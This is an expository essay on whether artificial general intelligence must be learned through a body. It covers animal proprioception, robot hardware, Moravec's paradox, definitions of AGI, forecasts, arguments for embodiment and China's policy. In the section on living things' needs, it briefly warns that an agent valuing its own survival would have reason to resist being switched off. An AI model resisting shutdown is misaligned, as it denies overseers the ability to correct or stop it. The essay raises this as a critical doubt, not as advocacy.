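# Robot hardware, animal bodies and the embodied route to general intelligence

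## Animal bodies, robot bodies and the two routes to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One of the oldest disagreements about how to build it is whether it has to learn through a body. Some researchers think a system can only learn general intelligence by sensing the world and acting in it, as animals and children do. Others think text and other digital data are enough, and that engineers can add a body later if needed. Alan Turing described both approaches at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One was to start the machine on an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give it the best sense organs available and teach it English. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

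Robot hardware matters to the choice between the two routes because the embodied route can go no faster than the available bodies allow. Present robots fall short of animals in stored energy, touch, self-repair and the way their parts work together. Looking at what an animal body does in an ordinary act helps show what a robot lacks.

### Taking keys from a pocket

A person walking up to a front door can reach into a coat pocket for keys without looking, because the nervous system keeps track of the arm. Receptors in the muscles signal how far each muscle is stretched, receptors in the tendons signal tension, and the skin and joints provide further signals. In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), Charles Sherrington gave the name proprioception to this sense of where the limbs are and what forces they bear.

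Goodwin, McCloskey and Matthews (1972), in *The Contribution of Muscle Afferents to Kinaesthesia*, showed how much the muscles contribute to the sense of limb position and movement. They vibrated the biceps tendon of volunteers who could not see the arm. Vibration makes the muscle's stretch receptors fire as though the muscle were lengthening, so the volunteers felt that their elbow was straighter than it was.

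Some animals also use proprioception for a task that an engineer might give to a central computer. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, describe how an insect coordinates its legs without a central controller to time them. Largely separate nerve circuits run the legs, but the body and the ground link them mechanically. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of every other leg on the ground bend or stretch at the same instant, and angle sensors in those joints detect the change. A neural network named WalkNet used the same principle to control a six-legged robot.

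A nervous system has to separate the sensations caused by its own movements from those caused by the world. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used a fly to work out how in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). When a striped drum rotates around a fly, the fly turns with the stripes. When the fly turns by itself, the stripes sweep across its eyes in the same way, but the reflex doesn't turn it back. The fly might switch the reflex off while it walks, or its brain might keep a copy of each motor command, use the copy to predict the resulting visual signal, and cancel that signal out.

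The two physiologists turned the fly's head upside down on its neck, which reversed the direction in which the stripes seemed to move. The fly then walked in circles, because the signal from its eyes added to the prediction instead of cancelling it. If the reflex had been off, the fly would have walked normally. Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion in the same year with fish whose eyes he had surgically inverted.

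People also rely on prediction to control their hands, and their predictions are richer than the fly's. Valero-Cuevas and Santello (2017), in *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp*, review evidence that people use their earlier handling of objects to predict what a planned action will feel like. The body's sensors are noisy and slow by engineering standards, and many are far from the part being controlled (the muscles that close the fingers are mostly in the forearm), so a hand that waited for feedback before each movement would fumble.

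Once the fingertips touch metal, they slide along a ring and press on an edge to tell a key from a coin. Valero-Cuevas and Santello call this active sensing, meaning movement to gain information, and compare it to a rat sweeping its whiskers over things. They report that some researchers regard the hand as a sense organ as much as a tool for moving objects. The skin of the hand has thousands of touch receptors.

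As the hand brings the keys to the lock, a different part of the system comes into play, one that deals with things near the body but not yet touching it. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues, in *Afferent Properties of Periarcuate Neurons in Macaque Monkeys* (1981), recorded from single nerve cells in the frontal cortex of monkeys and found some that responded both to a touch on part of the body and to the sight of an object close to that part. Graziano, Yap and Gross, in *Coding of Visual Space by Premotor Neurons* (1994), found that the region of space in which such a cell responds to objects moves with the arm but not with the eyes. These cells therefore register where an object is relative to the arm, which is the information a reach requires.

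Body-centred perception, which means sensing the world in relation to one's own body, consists of proprioception, the prediction of one's own sensations and this map of nearby space. The evidence comes from separate experiments on flies, monkeys and human elbows, and no single experiment has measured the whole loop in a person reaching for keys. The findings do fit together, though, and each component either has a counterpart in robots or is missing from them.

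### How a typical robot is built

A typical robot arm is a chain of stiff links with a motor at each joint. The electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a gearbox trades speed for force. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's angle, usually to a small fraction of a degree. Each joint adds one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way to move. Six are enough to bring a gripper to any position and orientation within reach, and many arms have seven. A humanoid robot also has legs, a battery, cameras, a sensor for tilt and acceleration, and one or more onboard computers. Engineers call any part that produces movement an actuator, so a robot's motors and an animal's muscles are both actuators.

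Robots have rotating motors largely because engineers have the mathematics to control them. Valero-Cuevas and Santello point out that engineers build what they can analyse, and that the theory of controlling torque, or turning force, at a joint is well developed. The controller usually contains an idealised model of the robot, which engineers fit to measurements of the actual robot. Some newer controllers keep revising the model as the robot moves.

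Encoders report a robot's posture far more exactly than muscle receptors report a person's. Relating that posture to what the camera sees takes a few steps of geometry. Say the camera sits on the wrist and the keys lie on a table. Image software works out where the keys are relative to the camera, a position $p_{cam}$. The encoders supply the joint angles $q$, and from these and the lengths of the links the computer works out $T(q)$, the position and orientation of the hand relative to the robot's base. A further transformation, $X$, describes how the camera sits on the hand. The position of the keys relative to the base is then

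$$p_{base} = T(q)\,X\,p_{cam}$$

The software then works backward to find joint angles that would put the gripper at that point, and the motors move the joints to those angles.

Engineers find $X$, the camera's position and orientation relative to the hand, by calibration because they can't measure it accurately with a ruler. The robot views a fixed marker from several poses. Between any two poses, the encoders give the movement of the hand, $A$, and the images give the movement of the camera, $B$, and the two must satisfy $AX = XB$. Shiu and Ahmad (1989), in *Calibration of Wrist-Mounted Robotic Sensors*, showed how to solve that equation. Errors in the joint readings also shift the gripper. A shoulder reading that is wrong by a tenth of a degree moves a gripper 80 centimetres away by about 1.4 millimetres. If somebody knocks the camera out of position, the robot's reaches will miss until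 the next calibration.

Many recent robots don't use the explicit geometry. They run a policy, a learned rule that turns camera images and joint angles into movements, with the relation between camera and arm implicit in the rule. This avoids calibration, but the relation holds only for arrangements of camera and arm reasonably close to those in the training data.

Neither method deals with contact. When such a robot puts its gripper into a coat pocket, the wrist camera shows cloth or nothing. The encoders show that a finger has stopped, and the motor current gives some idea of the force, though friction in the gears makes it less precise. Engineers can add touch sensors at the fingertips, but Valero-Cuevas and Santello note that this is where sensors get damaged.

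Robots and animals also differ in how much of a movement they leave to the body. Hoffmann and Pfeifer use Honda's humanoid Asimo as an example of the conventional approach of its day. Its controller planned a path for every joint, used stiff, powerful, fast-acting motors to follow that path, and constantly corrected the robot's balance. They contrast it with a machine that Tad McGeer described in 1990, which walked down a slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Its legs swung like pendulums, and their length, the distribution of mass and the shape of the feet produced the gait. Later versions with small motors walk on level ground. Two of these, from Cornell and Delft, sense only contact with the floor and switch their motors on or off once per step.

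The saving in energy is large. Hoffmann and Pfeifer give estimates from 2005 of the mechanical cost of transport, the work that the actuators put in divided by weight times distance:

- Cornell walker: 0.055
- people: about 0.05
- Asimo: 1.6

A body's shape and springiness can do work that the controller would otherwise have to do, which has been called morphological computation. This also helps with grasping. The Yokoi hand, a robot hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips, closes around quite different objects on the same "close" command. Asimo could climb stairs, though, while the original walker could only walk downhill. Figures from 2005 also don't settle how present humanoids compare.

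### Moravec's paradox

Early researchers were surprised that computers were much worse at handling objects than at reasoning. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that their reasoning programs could gather information directly from the world. The usual sources for this work are the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and his shorter account, *The Universal Robot* (1991). The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec rated them below a six-month-old child. The disparity remained in 1991, by which time two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players.

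*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) argues that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it ...". This observation, that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the machinery so much that they do not notice it working. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not yet very good at it.

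The paradox is hard to dispute as a description of AI research up to about 1990, but it describes what researchers had managed by then, and that can change. The half about perception is now more out of date than the half about movement. The first draft of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, already listed image recognition, speech recognition and even driving among the human tasks that narrow AI systems were tackling successfully, but it did not list finding keys by touch.

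*Mind Children* also claims that reasoning is a thin layer on top of the older skills of sensing and moving, and works only because they support it. This claim is quoted less often than the paradox but matters more here. The paradox alone suggests building reasoning first, because it is easier for machines, and leaving hands for later. If the claim about reasoning is right, a machine without those older skills may reason less well than it appears to. Both plans, reasoning first and body first, have serious followers.

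### Three routes

The **embodied-first route** is the plan to reach general intelligence by having systems learn through a body that senses and acts. Hoffmann and Pfeifer argue that behaviour arises from the brain, body and surroundings together, and that a moving body gives its sensory signals a regularity that makes them easier to learn from. They dismiss "intelligence requires a body" as the trivial version of the idea.

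Their case studies cover walking, grasping, seeing and sorting things into categories, but not planning, abstract reasoning or language. To extend their account to these abilities, they propose two ideas. A body schema is a system's model of its own body, and a forward model predicts the result of a movement before the movement is over, much as the fly's brain does with its copy of the command. Their opponents mainly doubt that these ideas can extend the account as far as mathematics or law.

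People who support embodiment can still doubt the robots now on sale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes embodied intelligence as the work of his whole career. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps many billions, being spent to train today's humanoids will not teach them dexterity, the skilled handling of varied objects.

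The **language-first route** aims to reach general intelligence from text and other digital data, adding bodies later if at all. Large language models are its main product so far. Its supporters can fully accept Moravec's paradox and see it as a reason to work on language before bodies.

The **combined route** trains a model on language and images, then trains it further to control robots, producing a vision-language-action model. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides the making of such models into stages. Pre-training supplies general knowledge and habits of behaviour. Supervised training then turns these into a policy that a robot can execute, and reinforcement learning improves the policy based on the results of its actions.

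The combined route is closer to the language-first route than its name suggests, because the model acquires most of its knowledge before any robot moves. If practice with a robot improves only the model's movements, the body plays a minor part in its general intelligence. Evidence that practice also improves general reasoning would bring the combined route closer to the embodied-first route and give the embodied-first view some support, even when training starts from text.

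### Whether AGI needs a body by definition

People who disagree about the route to general intelligence often define general intelligence differently. If a definition of AGI includes physical work, the finished system needs a body or control of one, but whether it has to *learn* through a body is a separate question. A supporter of the language-first route may accept a physical test and plan to pass it last, while a supporter of the embodied-first route may accept a purely intellectual test and maintain that no disembodied system will pass it.

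Definitions of general intelligence differ on the role of physical ability. The best-known comparison, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, examined nine definitions and case studies from the 1950s onwards. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it concluded that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and tests AI systems with the kinds of tasks that psychologists use on people. Its ten scores cover abilities such as knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and hearing, but not movement or touch.

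By contrast, in a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects many definitions of AGI, notes that this one requires an embodied system. The Shanghai monograph uses a separate term, physical AGI, for the hoped-for general system in the physical world.

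OpenAI's definition, which the same collection quotes, falls in between: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, but because the definition says "most", a system could meet it without doing all the physical work. How much it could skip depends on how one adds up the value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites this kind of ambiguity as a reason to drop the term AGI from policy. It argues that AI systems could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars". It proposes watching instead for specific dangerous abilities: advanced cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research. None of these appears to require a robot.

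Metaculus has a pair of questions that differ on exactly this point. Its first draft, an early wording of what is now the question on the "first weakly general AI system", set four conditions for a single unified system:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles, the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
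- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under a hundred hours of play

A computer on a desk could meet all of them.

The question on the "first general AI system" does require a robot task. Its criteria, in a March 2026 copy at Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, include general robotic capabilities of the kind that would let a system assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. This requirement is weaker than it looks because one successful demonstration is enough, which does not test reliability. The system also works "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the developers can choose a hand that suits model kits.

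In late October 2026, Metaculus's question list gave a median forecast of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the first general system, which needs a robot, from about 1,900. A year earlier, the page for the weakly general question (Anthony, 2020) gave 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The forecast for the weaker system has therefore moved about six weeks earlier, while the forecast for the general system has moved more than two and a half years earlier. The gap between them has shrunk from well over five years to just over three.

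The general question is also harder in ways that don't involve a body. It requires the machine to pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio allowed, in which the judges try to unmask it, and to average at least 90% accuracy on a broad set of questions from many fields. Those three years are therefore not just the extra time forecasters expect a body to take.

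## The case for building general intelligence through a body

Turing had considered the embodied approach and rejected it two years before he recommended trying both. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he imagined replacing each part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which he thought would put ordinary citizens in serious danger, and even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and try it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, though he worried that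 learning languages depended too much on sense organs and movement.

Supporters of the embodied route agree that it is the sure way to general intelligence, and think that leaving out the body loses more time than it saves. In the best-known early statement of this view, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) held that a system's representations have to be grounded in the physical world, and that "the world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date and a robot can look again. His group's robot Herbert collected drink cans from offices at MIT. The part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm and then stopped, without sending the arm any information about the can. When the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped, the arm began to reach, and when something came between the fingers, the hand closed.

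Like Moravec, Brooks pointed out that sensing and moving took nearly all of evolutionary time to develop. He concluded that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a system could sense and move.

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard shifted the emphasis from whether intelligence needs a body to what a particular body's shape and materials contribute to behaviour.

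Recent arguments for embodiment are partly a response to language models. In *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl accept that language models may be one component of a general system, but think true understanding is possible only for agents that "live in the world and learn of it by interacting with it". In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), published in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, objects to the plan of joining separate models of text, images and action into one. He would instead "treat embodiment and interaction with the environment as primary". In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents.

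These writers mean different things by a body. Spiegel means a system that can repair a car or untie a knot, while Paolo and his co-authors count a router that learns to manage telecommunications traffic as embodied. The view is easier to assess as four separate arguments, each requiring a different degree of embodiment.

### Concepts get their meaning from sensing and acting

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries. Supporters of embodiment think a language model is in the same position, because it learns that "fire" appears near "heat", "smoke" and "danger" without ever encountering a fire.

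Language models seem to know what words mean, and Spiegel explains how they could seem to without knowing. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system that had never perceived either could also reject it, by treating it as a grammatical error. It could put "the fridge" and "the apple" in different word classes and learn a rule that words from the first class can't be "in" words from the second. A person could never learn enough of these rules, but a model trained on an enormous amount of text could. Spiegel conjectures, but does not show, that language models work roughly like this.

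Grounding matters to AGI, in the sense of ability, only if it affects what a system can do. If an ungrounded system did a lawyer's job as well as a lawyer, Harnad could still maintain that it understood nothing of the law, but it would be no less capable. Spiegel therefore relies on a different point, that some problems can't be turned into symbols at all. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. This is convincing for physical work like sweeping, but it counts against the language-first route only if AGI has to include such work, and definitions differ on that.

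The argument from meaning requires, at minimum, a system with senses that can move around in a three-dimensional world. Such a system could learn that fridges are bigger than apples. Some versions of the argument require more. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson trace abstract ideas back to bodily experience, such as "more" to things piling up and "understanding" to grasping an object. A camera on wheels could watch things pile up, but it would need a hand to grasp them. Adding pictures to a language model does not satisfy Harnad either. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), he argued in 2024 that this only replaces the Chinese dictionary with one that pairs Chinese words with images, which the model still takes in as statistics.

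### Acting reveals causes that watching does not

Imagine two lamps, A and B, that are always on together or off together, each half of the time. In one house, lamp A's circuit powers lamp B. In another house, a hidden timer controls both lamps. Somebody who only watches will record exactly the same thing in each house:

$$P(B \text{ on} \mid A \text{ on}) = 1$$

Now the observer switches lamp A on by hand at random moments. In the house where A powers B, lamp B comes on every time. In the house with the timer, B is on only half the time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(\cdot)$ for such an action, so $P(B \text{ on} \mid do(A \text{ on}))$ is 1 in the first house and 0.5 in the second. Pearl distinguishes questions about what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Answering the last two kinds from observations requires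 assumptions about causes.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) uses an example from Goddu and colleagues. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that a light will go from green to yellow to red. That prediction doesn't help if the light breaks or somebody has to stop the traffic, because the system hasn't learned what would change the sequence.

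Supporters most often cite an experiment on kittens. *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963) describes how Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, turning the carousel, while the other rode in a box and saw much the same stripes go by. Outside these sessions the kittens lived in the dark. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop, but those that rode did neither.

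Paolo and colleagues present this as evidence that interaction is vital to cognitive abilities in general, but the tests measured only whether the kittens could use sight to guide movement. The riders caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. They also had bodies, and could move their heads and legs inside the box. Work by Alison Gopnik and colleagues in 2004, which Bakshi cites, is more relevant. It concerns children as young as two, who work out what causes what by handling things and seeing what happens.

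Of the four arguments, this one has the firmest basis, because the part about the lamps is mathematics. Any loop of action and feedback meets its requirement, including a program that changes a line of code, runs it and checks the result. The lamp example shows that somebody has to intervene, but a learner need not do every experiment itself. Most doctors know that a drug works because somebody else ran the trial, and the written record contains many such reports.

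Bakshi describes further evidence from CLadder, a test with questions at each of Pearl's three levels. Leading language models got nearly full marks on questions about what one sees but did much worse on the other two levels, and their scores dropped sharply when testers renamed the variables. These results run only to early 2026, and such results go out of date quickly. The questions were also written, so the results do not show whether acting in the world would have helped.

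### Bodies do part of the computing

McGeer's walker, which walks down a slope with no motor, sensor or computer, is the standard example of morphological computation. Its simplest model is a rimless wheel whose spokes are the legs. All the weight is at the hub, the legs have length $l$ with an angle $2\alpha$ between neighbours, and the wheel is on a slope of angle $\gamma$.

Two things happen on each step. The hub ends up lower than it started, by $2l\sin\alpha\sin\gamma$, and the fall adds speed. Then the next foot hits the ground, and the impact cuts the speed to $\cos 2\alpha$ of what it was. If $\omega_n$ is the rate at which the hub is turning about the planted foot just after footfall number $n$, then

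$$\omega_{n+1}^2 = \cos^2(2\alpha)\left(\omega_n^2 + \frac{4g}{l}\sin\alpha\,\sin\gamma\right)$$

With 30 degrees between the legs, $\cos^2(2\alpha)$ is 0.75. If a shove makes $\omega^2$ too large, the excess falls to three-quarters of its initial value after one step and about 6% after ten. The effect of a push from the front dies away at the same rate, provided the push doesn't stop the wheel. An engineer would normally use a sensor and a controller to correct the speed. Here the impacts correct it, because a faster wheel loses more energy at each one.

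With legs 80 centimetres long and a slope of 3 degrees, the model settles at roughly a metre a second, a slow human walk. All its energy comes from the slope, so its cost of transport is the sine of the angle, about 0.05, close to the estimate for people. It stops on slopes of less than about 1.1 degrees because it can't get over the top of its own leg. Hoffmann and Pfeifer note that the real machine also works only on inclines of certain angles.

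Hoffmann and Pfeifer give other examples in which a body deals with a disturbance that nobody programmed it for. A simulated one-legged hopper, with a motor at the hip and a spring in the lower leg, lands on an unexpected step in the ground and returns to a steady gait while the motor runs exactly as before. A gripper made from a bag of ground coffee needs no sensors. It moulds itself around an object, and then a pump sucks out the air so that the grains jam and hold the object. Hoffmann and Pfeifer see the body as working with the brain, not replacing it, and they say that versatile movement still needs control.

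This argument requires at least a physical body in rich contact with physical things, because it relies on physical processes to replace computation. A simulated walker saves no computation, because a computer has to calculate every footfall.

A body's mechanics can certainly reduce the computing needed for walking, but it is uncertain whether the same approach leads to general intelligence. In principle, someone with plenty of computing power could do without the saving, and it isn't clear what the physical equivalent would be for writing a contract. Pfeifer's school hopes to get from walking to general intelligence through a system's models of its own body and movements, but that part of the programme is still mostly a proposal.

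### A living thing's needs give it goals of its own

Rafiee and Sutton use the source of a system's standard of success to describe how far present AI systems are from living things. A program that learns from labelled examples has its answers marked from outside. A thermostat measures its error by comparing the temperature with a setting, but somebody chose the setting. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its results, but it still relies on a reward that its designers defined. For an animal, by contrast, things are good or bad because it has to keep itself alive.

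Paolo and his co-authors argue that language models give false but plausible answers because they lack "care". A system with nothing at stake, they argue, has no reason to prefer the truth. They want agents that prioritise their own continued existence and their bonds with people. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues make a similar argument in an article described on the website of USC Chan, the University of Southern California's occupational therapy division. Living things have to keep their internal state stable and estimate risks, which restrains their behaviour, and the researchers think similar mechanisms would restrain AI.

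Some evidence comes from people. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who could still reason logically but had lost the bodily signals that normally accompany choices, and who made bad decisions as a result. They had grown up with those signals, though, so the cases don't show whether somebody could do without them from the start.

This argument requires at least a body that maintains itself, and no current robot has one. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest it could involve maintaining a charged battery, intact hardware or learned skill.

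Two doubts apply to the argument from needs more than to the others. Hardly any definition of AGI includes having goals of one's own, and a system that took all its goals from people could still do most intellectual work. It is also questionable whether anyone should want to build a system with needs of its own. Paolo and colleagues say that adjusting an agent's goals is easier than cleaning up its training data, but designers don't set the goals that arise from self-preservation. An agent that values its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off. The example Paolo and colleagues give, social media recommendation systems, is not reassuring. They regard these systems as closer to embodiment than language models are, because the systems learn by interacting with people and survive only if they hold people's attention, but they acknowledge that this can encourage addiction.

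### How much body each argument requires

| Argument | Least body | Something that has it | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts get their meaning from sensing and acting | Senses and movement in a three-dimensional world | A wheeled robot with a camera | A model trained only on text |
| Acting reveals causes | Any loop of action and feedback | A learning network router, or a program that runs and revises code | A model trained only on recorded video |
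| Bodies do part of the computing | Rich physical contact | McGeer's walker, the coffee gripper | A character in a simulator |
| Needs give a living thing its own goals | A body that maintains itself | A bacterium | Any present robot |

The argument from causes is the best supported and requires the least, since a software agent that can try things out would satisfy it. The case for physical robots rests on the walker and on the versions of the argument from meaning that involve touching and grasping, but there is little evidence connecting either to reasoning.

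*NeuroAI and Beyond* counts simulated systems as embodied, as long as they sense and act on their surroundings and keep an identity over time. Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis that embodiment is necessary could therefore be right even if nobody needed to build a robot, provided that a simulated body is good enough.

### People born without limbs, sight or touch

People who have missed some bodily experiences from birth don't think less well, which is evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on having a full set of them.

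In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested the theory that people understand another person's movement by silently rehearsing it in their own motor system. They studied people born with no arms or very short ones, who had never made the movements in question. Across eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand actions as efficiently as everybody else.

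Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, offers a test of whether intelligence depends on movement. Children with severe forms never walk and may hardly be able to move. In a 2002 study by Arne von Gontard and colleagues, children and teenagers with the disease scored at least as well on intelligence tests as healthy ones. People born without a working copy of the gene PIEZO2 have almost no sense of where their limbs are and very poor touch. Clinical descriptions of them focus on difficulties with movement, not thinking.

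*Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, follows a girl who was blind from birth. She learned the verbs "look" and "see" early and used them sensibly. When asked to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. When told she could touch an object but not "look" at it, she tapped it, and when told she could look, she ran her hands all over it.

Defenders of the embodied view can reasonably reply that all of these people have bodies. The blind girl had hands, and a child who can't walk can turn its eyes, cry, and see who comes. All of them get hungry. Defenders take the cases to show that one channel can stand in for another and that no particular organ is essential. The girl's use of "look" even supports the argument from meaning, since she attached a word she had heard from sighted people to something she did herself.

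Accepting this reply means giving up the strong claims about particular kinds of experience, such as the claim that nobody can understand grasping without having grasped. The remaining claim is that a person needs *some* interaction with the world. No human case can test it, because nobody has ever grown up with none.

A second reply appeals to ancestry. People born without arms inherit brains that evolved in creatures with arms, so they benefit indirectly from experience they never had. Paolo and colleagues compare a language model inside an embodied agent to the built-in expectations of a newborn. But if a brain can inherit this benefit, a model might inherit it from text, which people with bodies wrote. Someone who relies on ancestry has to explain why genes can pass on the benefit and text can't. One possible explanation is that text leaves out what people never put into words, which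 is plausible for a sense of balance but less so for most office work.

### How far the evidence goes

Supporters often point out that every known intelligent being has a body. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence". These examples show that intelligence can arise in a body, but not that it requires one, since all known intelligent beings also share other traits, such as having a metabolism and parents, that may not be necessary for intelligence.

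Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to set out 23 candidate requirements for general intelligence. The work is argument and synthesis, with no new experiments. He examines six of the requirements in depth, including embodiment, and rates the evidence for embodiment as good but more contested than the evidence for grounding or causal reasoning. He writes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a disembodied system cannot reach general intelligence. He defends the moderate claim that bodily experience supplies mental structures that training on language alone can't.

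Bakshi may not have shown even that. His evidence is that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, as when infants handle objects before they can talk. This describes how people acquire the concepts, but leaves open whether a system could acquire them, or something that does the same job, in another way. His own test for including a requirement is that *any* general intelligence would need it, not only the human kind, and he can hardly apply that test with humans as the only example.

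Bakshi observes that the combined route reverses the order in which a child learns. The model gets its concepts of "cup" and "gently" mostly from web data, and then trains on robot data. He calls this a developmental inversion. Experiments could test whether the order matters, and showing that it does would considerably strengthen the case for embodiment.

Bakshi agrees with *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a body would not be enough. For example, he says an agent could have an ideal body and a lifetime of experience and still take no part in culture, the process by which people pass on knowledge and build on it.

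### China's embodied AI policy

While researchers argue about whether general intelligence needs a body, the Chinese state has put money behind the idea. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trace the policy through official documents. The main steps are:

- **May 2023:** Beijing's city government lists embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore in its measures for promoting general AI.
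- **November 2023:** the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology calls for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models.
- **October 2024:** the national standards library issues a scale for grading embodied intelligence, on which the final stage is AGI.
- **February 2025:** Beijing adopts a plan for 2025 to 2027 that aims at more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).
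- **March 2025:** Premier Li Qiang includes embodied intelligence in the annual Government Work Report for the first time.
- **October 2025:** the Communist Party's Central Committee names it as a target for accelerated development.

Local governments have followed by opening innovation centres in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hefei, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities. Haidian, the university district of Beijing, has 297 companies in the field. Eight leading universities have announced plans for a degree in the field.

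Hannas and colleagues find two motives for pursuing embodied AI. The first is economic, since robots and other machines with AI in them are useful to a manufacturing country whether or not they lead to AGI. The second is a belief that large language models will stall. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the way to AGI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says language models compute inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

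Few of these people want to start again without language models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming says a language model can serve as the robot's brain, and the ministry recommends much the same in its guidance. Most of the Chinese programme follows what this report calls the combined route. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists large models, embodied models and brain emulation as three paths to AGI, and the government is funding more than one. The official idea of a body is also broad, since Haidian's plan covers virtual environments as well as physical ones.

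The policy is weak evidence that the embodied view is correct. The economic motive would justify most of the spending by itself, and the tasks in Beijing's plan (sensors, motion control, components, chips) are those a country would choose if it only wanted a robot industry. Hannas and colleagues quote many supporters and few doubters, and they warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI. They also say it is hard to tell from outside how well Chinese laboratories are transferring skills from simulation to real robots, or how much of the work will speed up AGI rather than only make better machines. They recommend that the United States and its allies monitor the programme, test its claims against benchmarks, and consider approaches to AGI other than scaling up language models.

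## The case for building it from language first

People who would build general intelligence from language first can accept that human concepts grow out of sensing and acting. They argue that people have already done both and written down much of what they learned, so a machine that learns from this record can skip the slowest part. It can then practise on software, which is fast and doesn't break, and later help engineers with the robots. In 1948, Turing preferred a brain with little or no body for similar practical reasons.

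### What text records about the world

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why he expected so much from text. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sutskever holds that predicting it well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the thoughts and feelings behind what people write. He thinks such a model could even surpass the people it learned from, because one could ask it what somebody wiser than any of them would do.

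This describes a very good predictor, but an actual model might rely on shortcuts, as Spiegel conjectures with his fridge and apple. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small network that plays Othello relied on shortcuts. They trained it only on lists of moves, with no rules or picture of the board, yet could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network switched to moves that were legal on the new one. It had reconstructed the board from the lists of moves alone. Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, though, so the result doesn't show that a network could reconstruct a kitchen this way.

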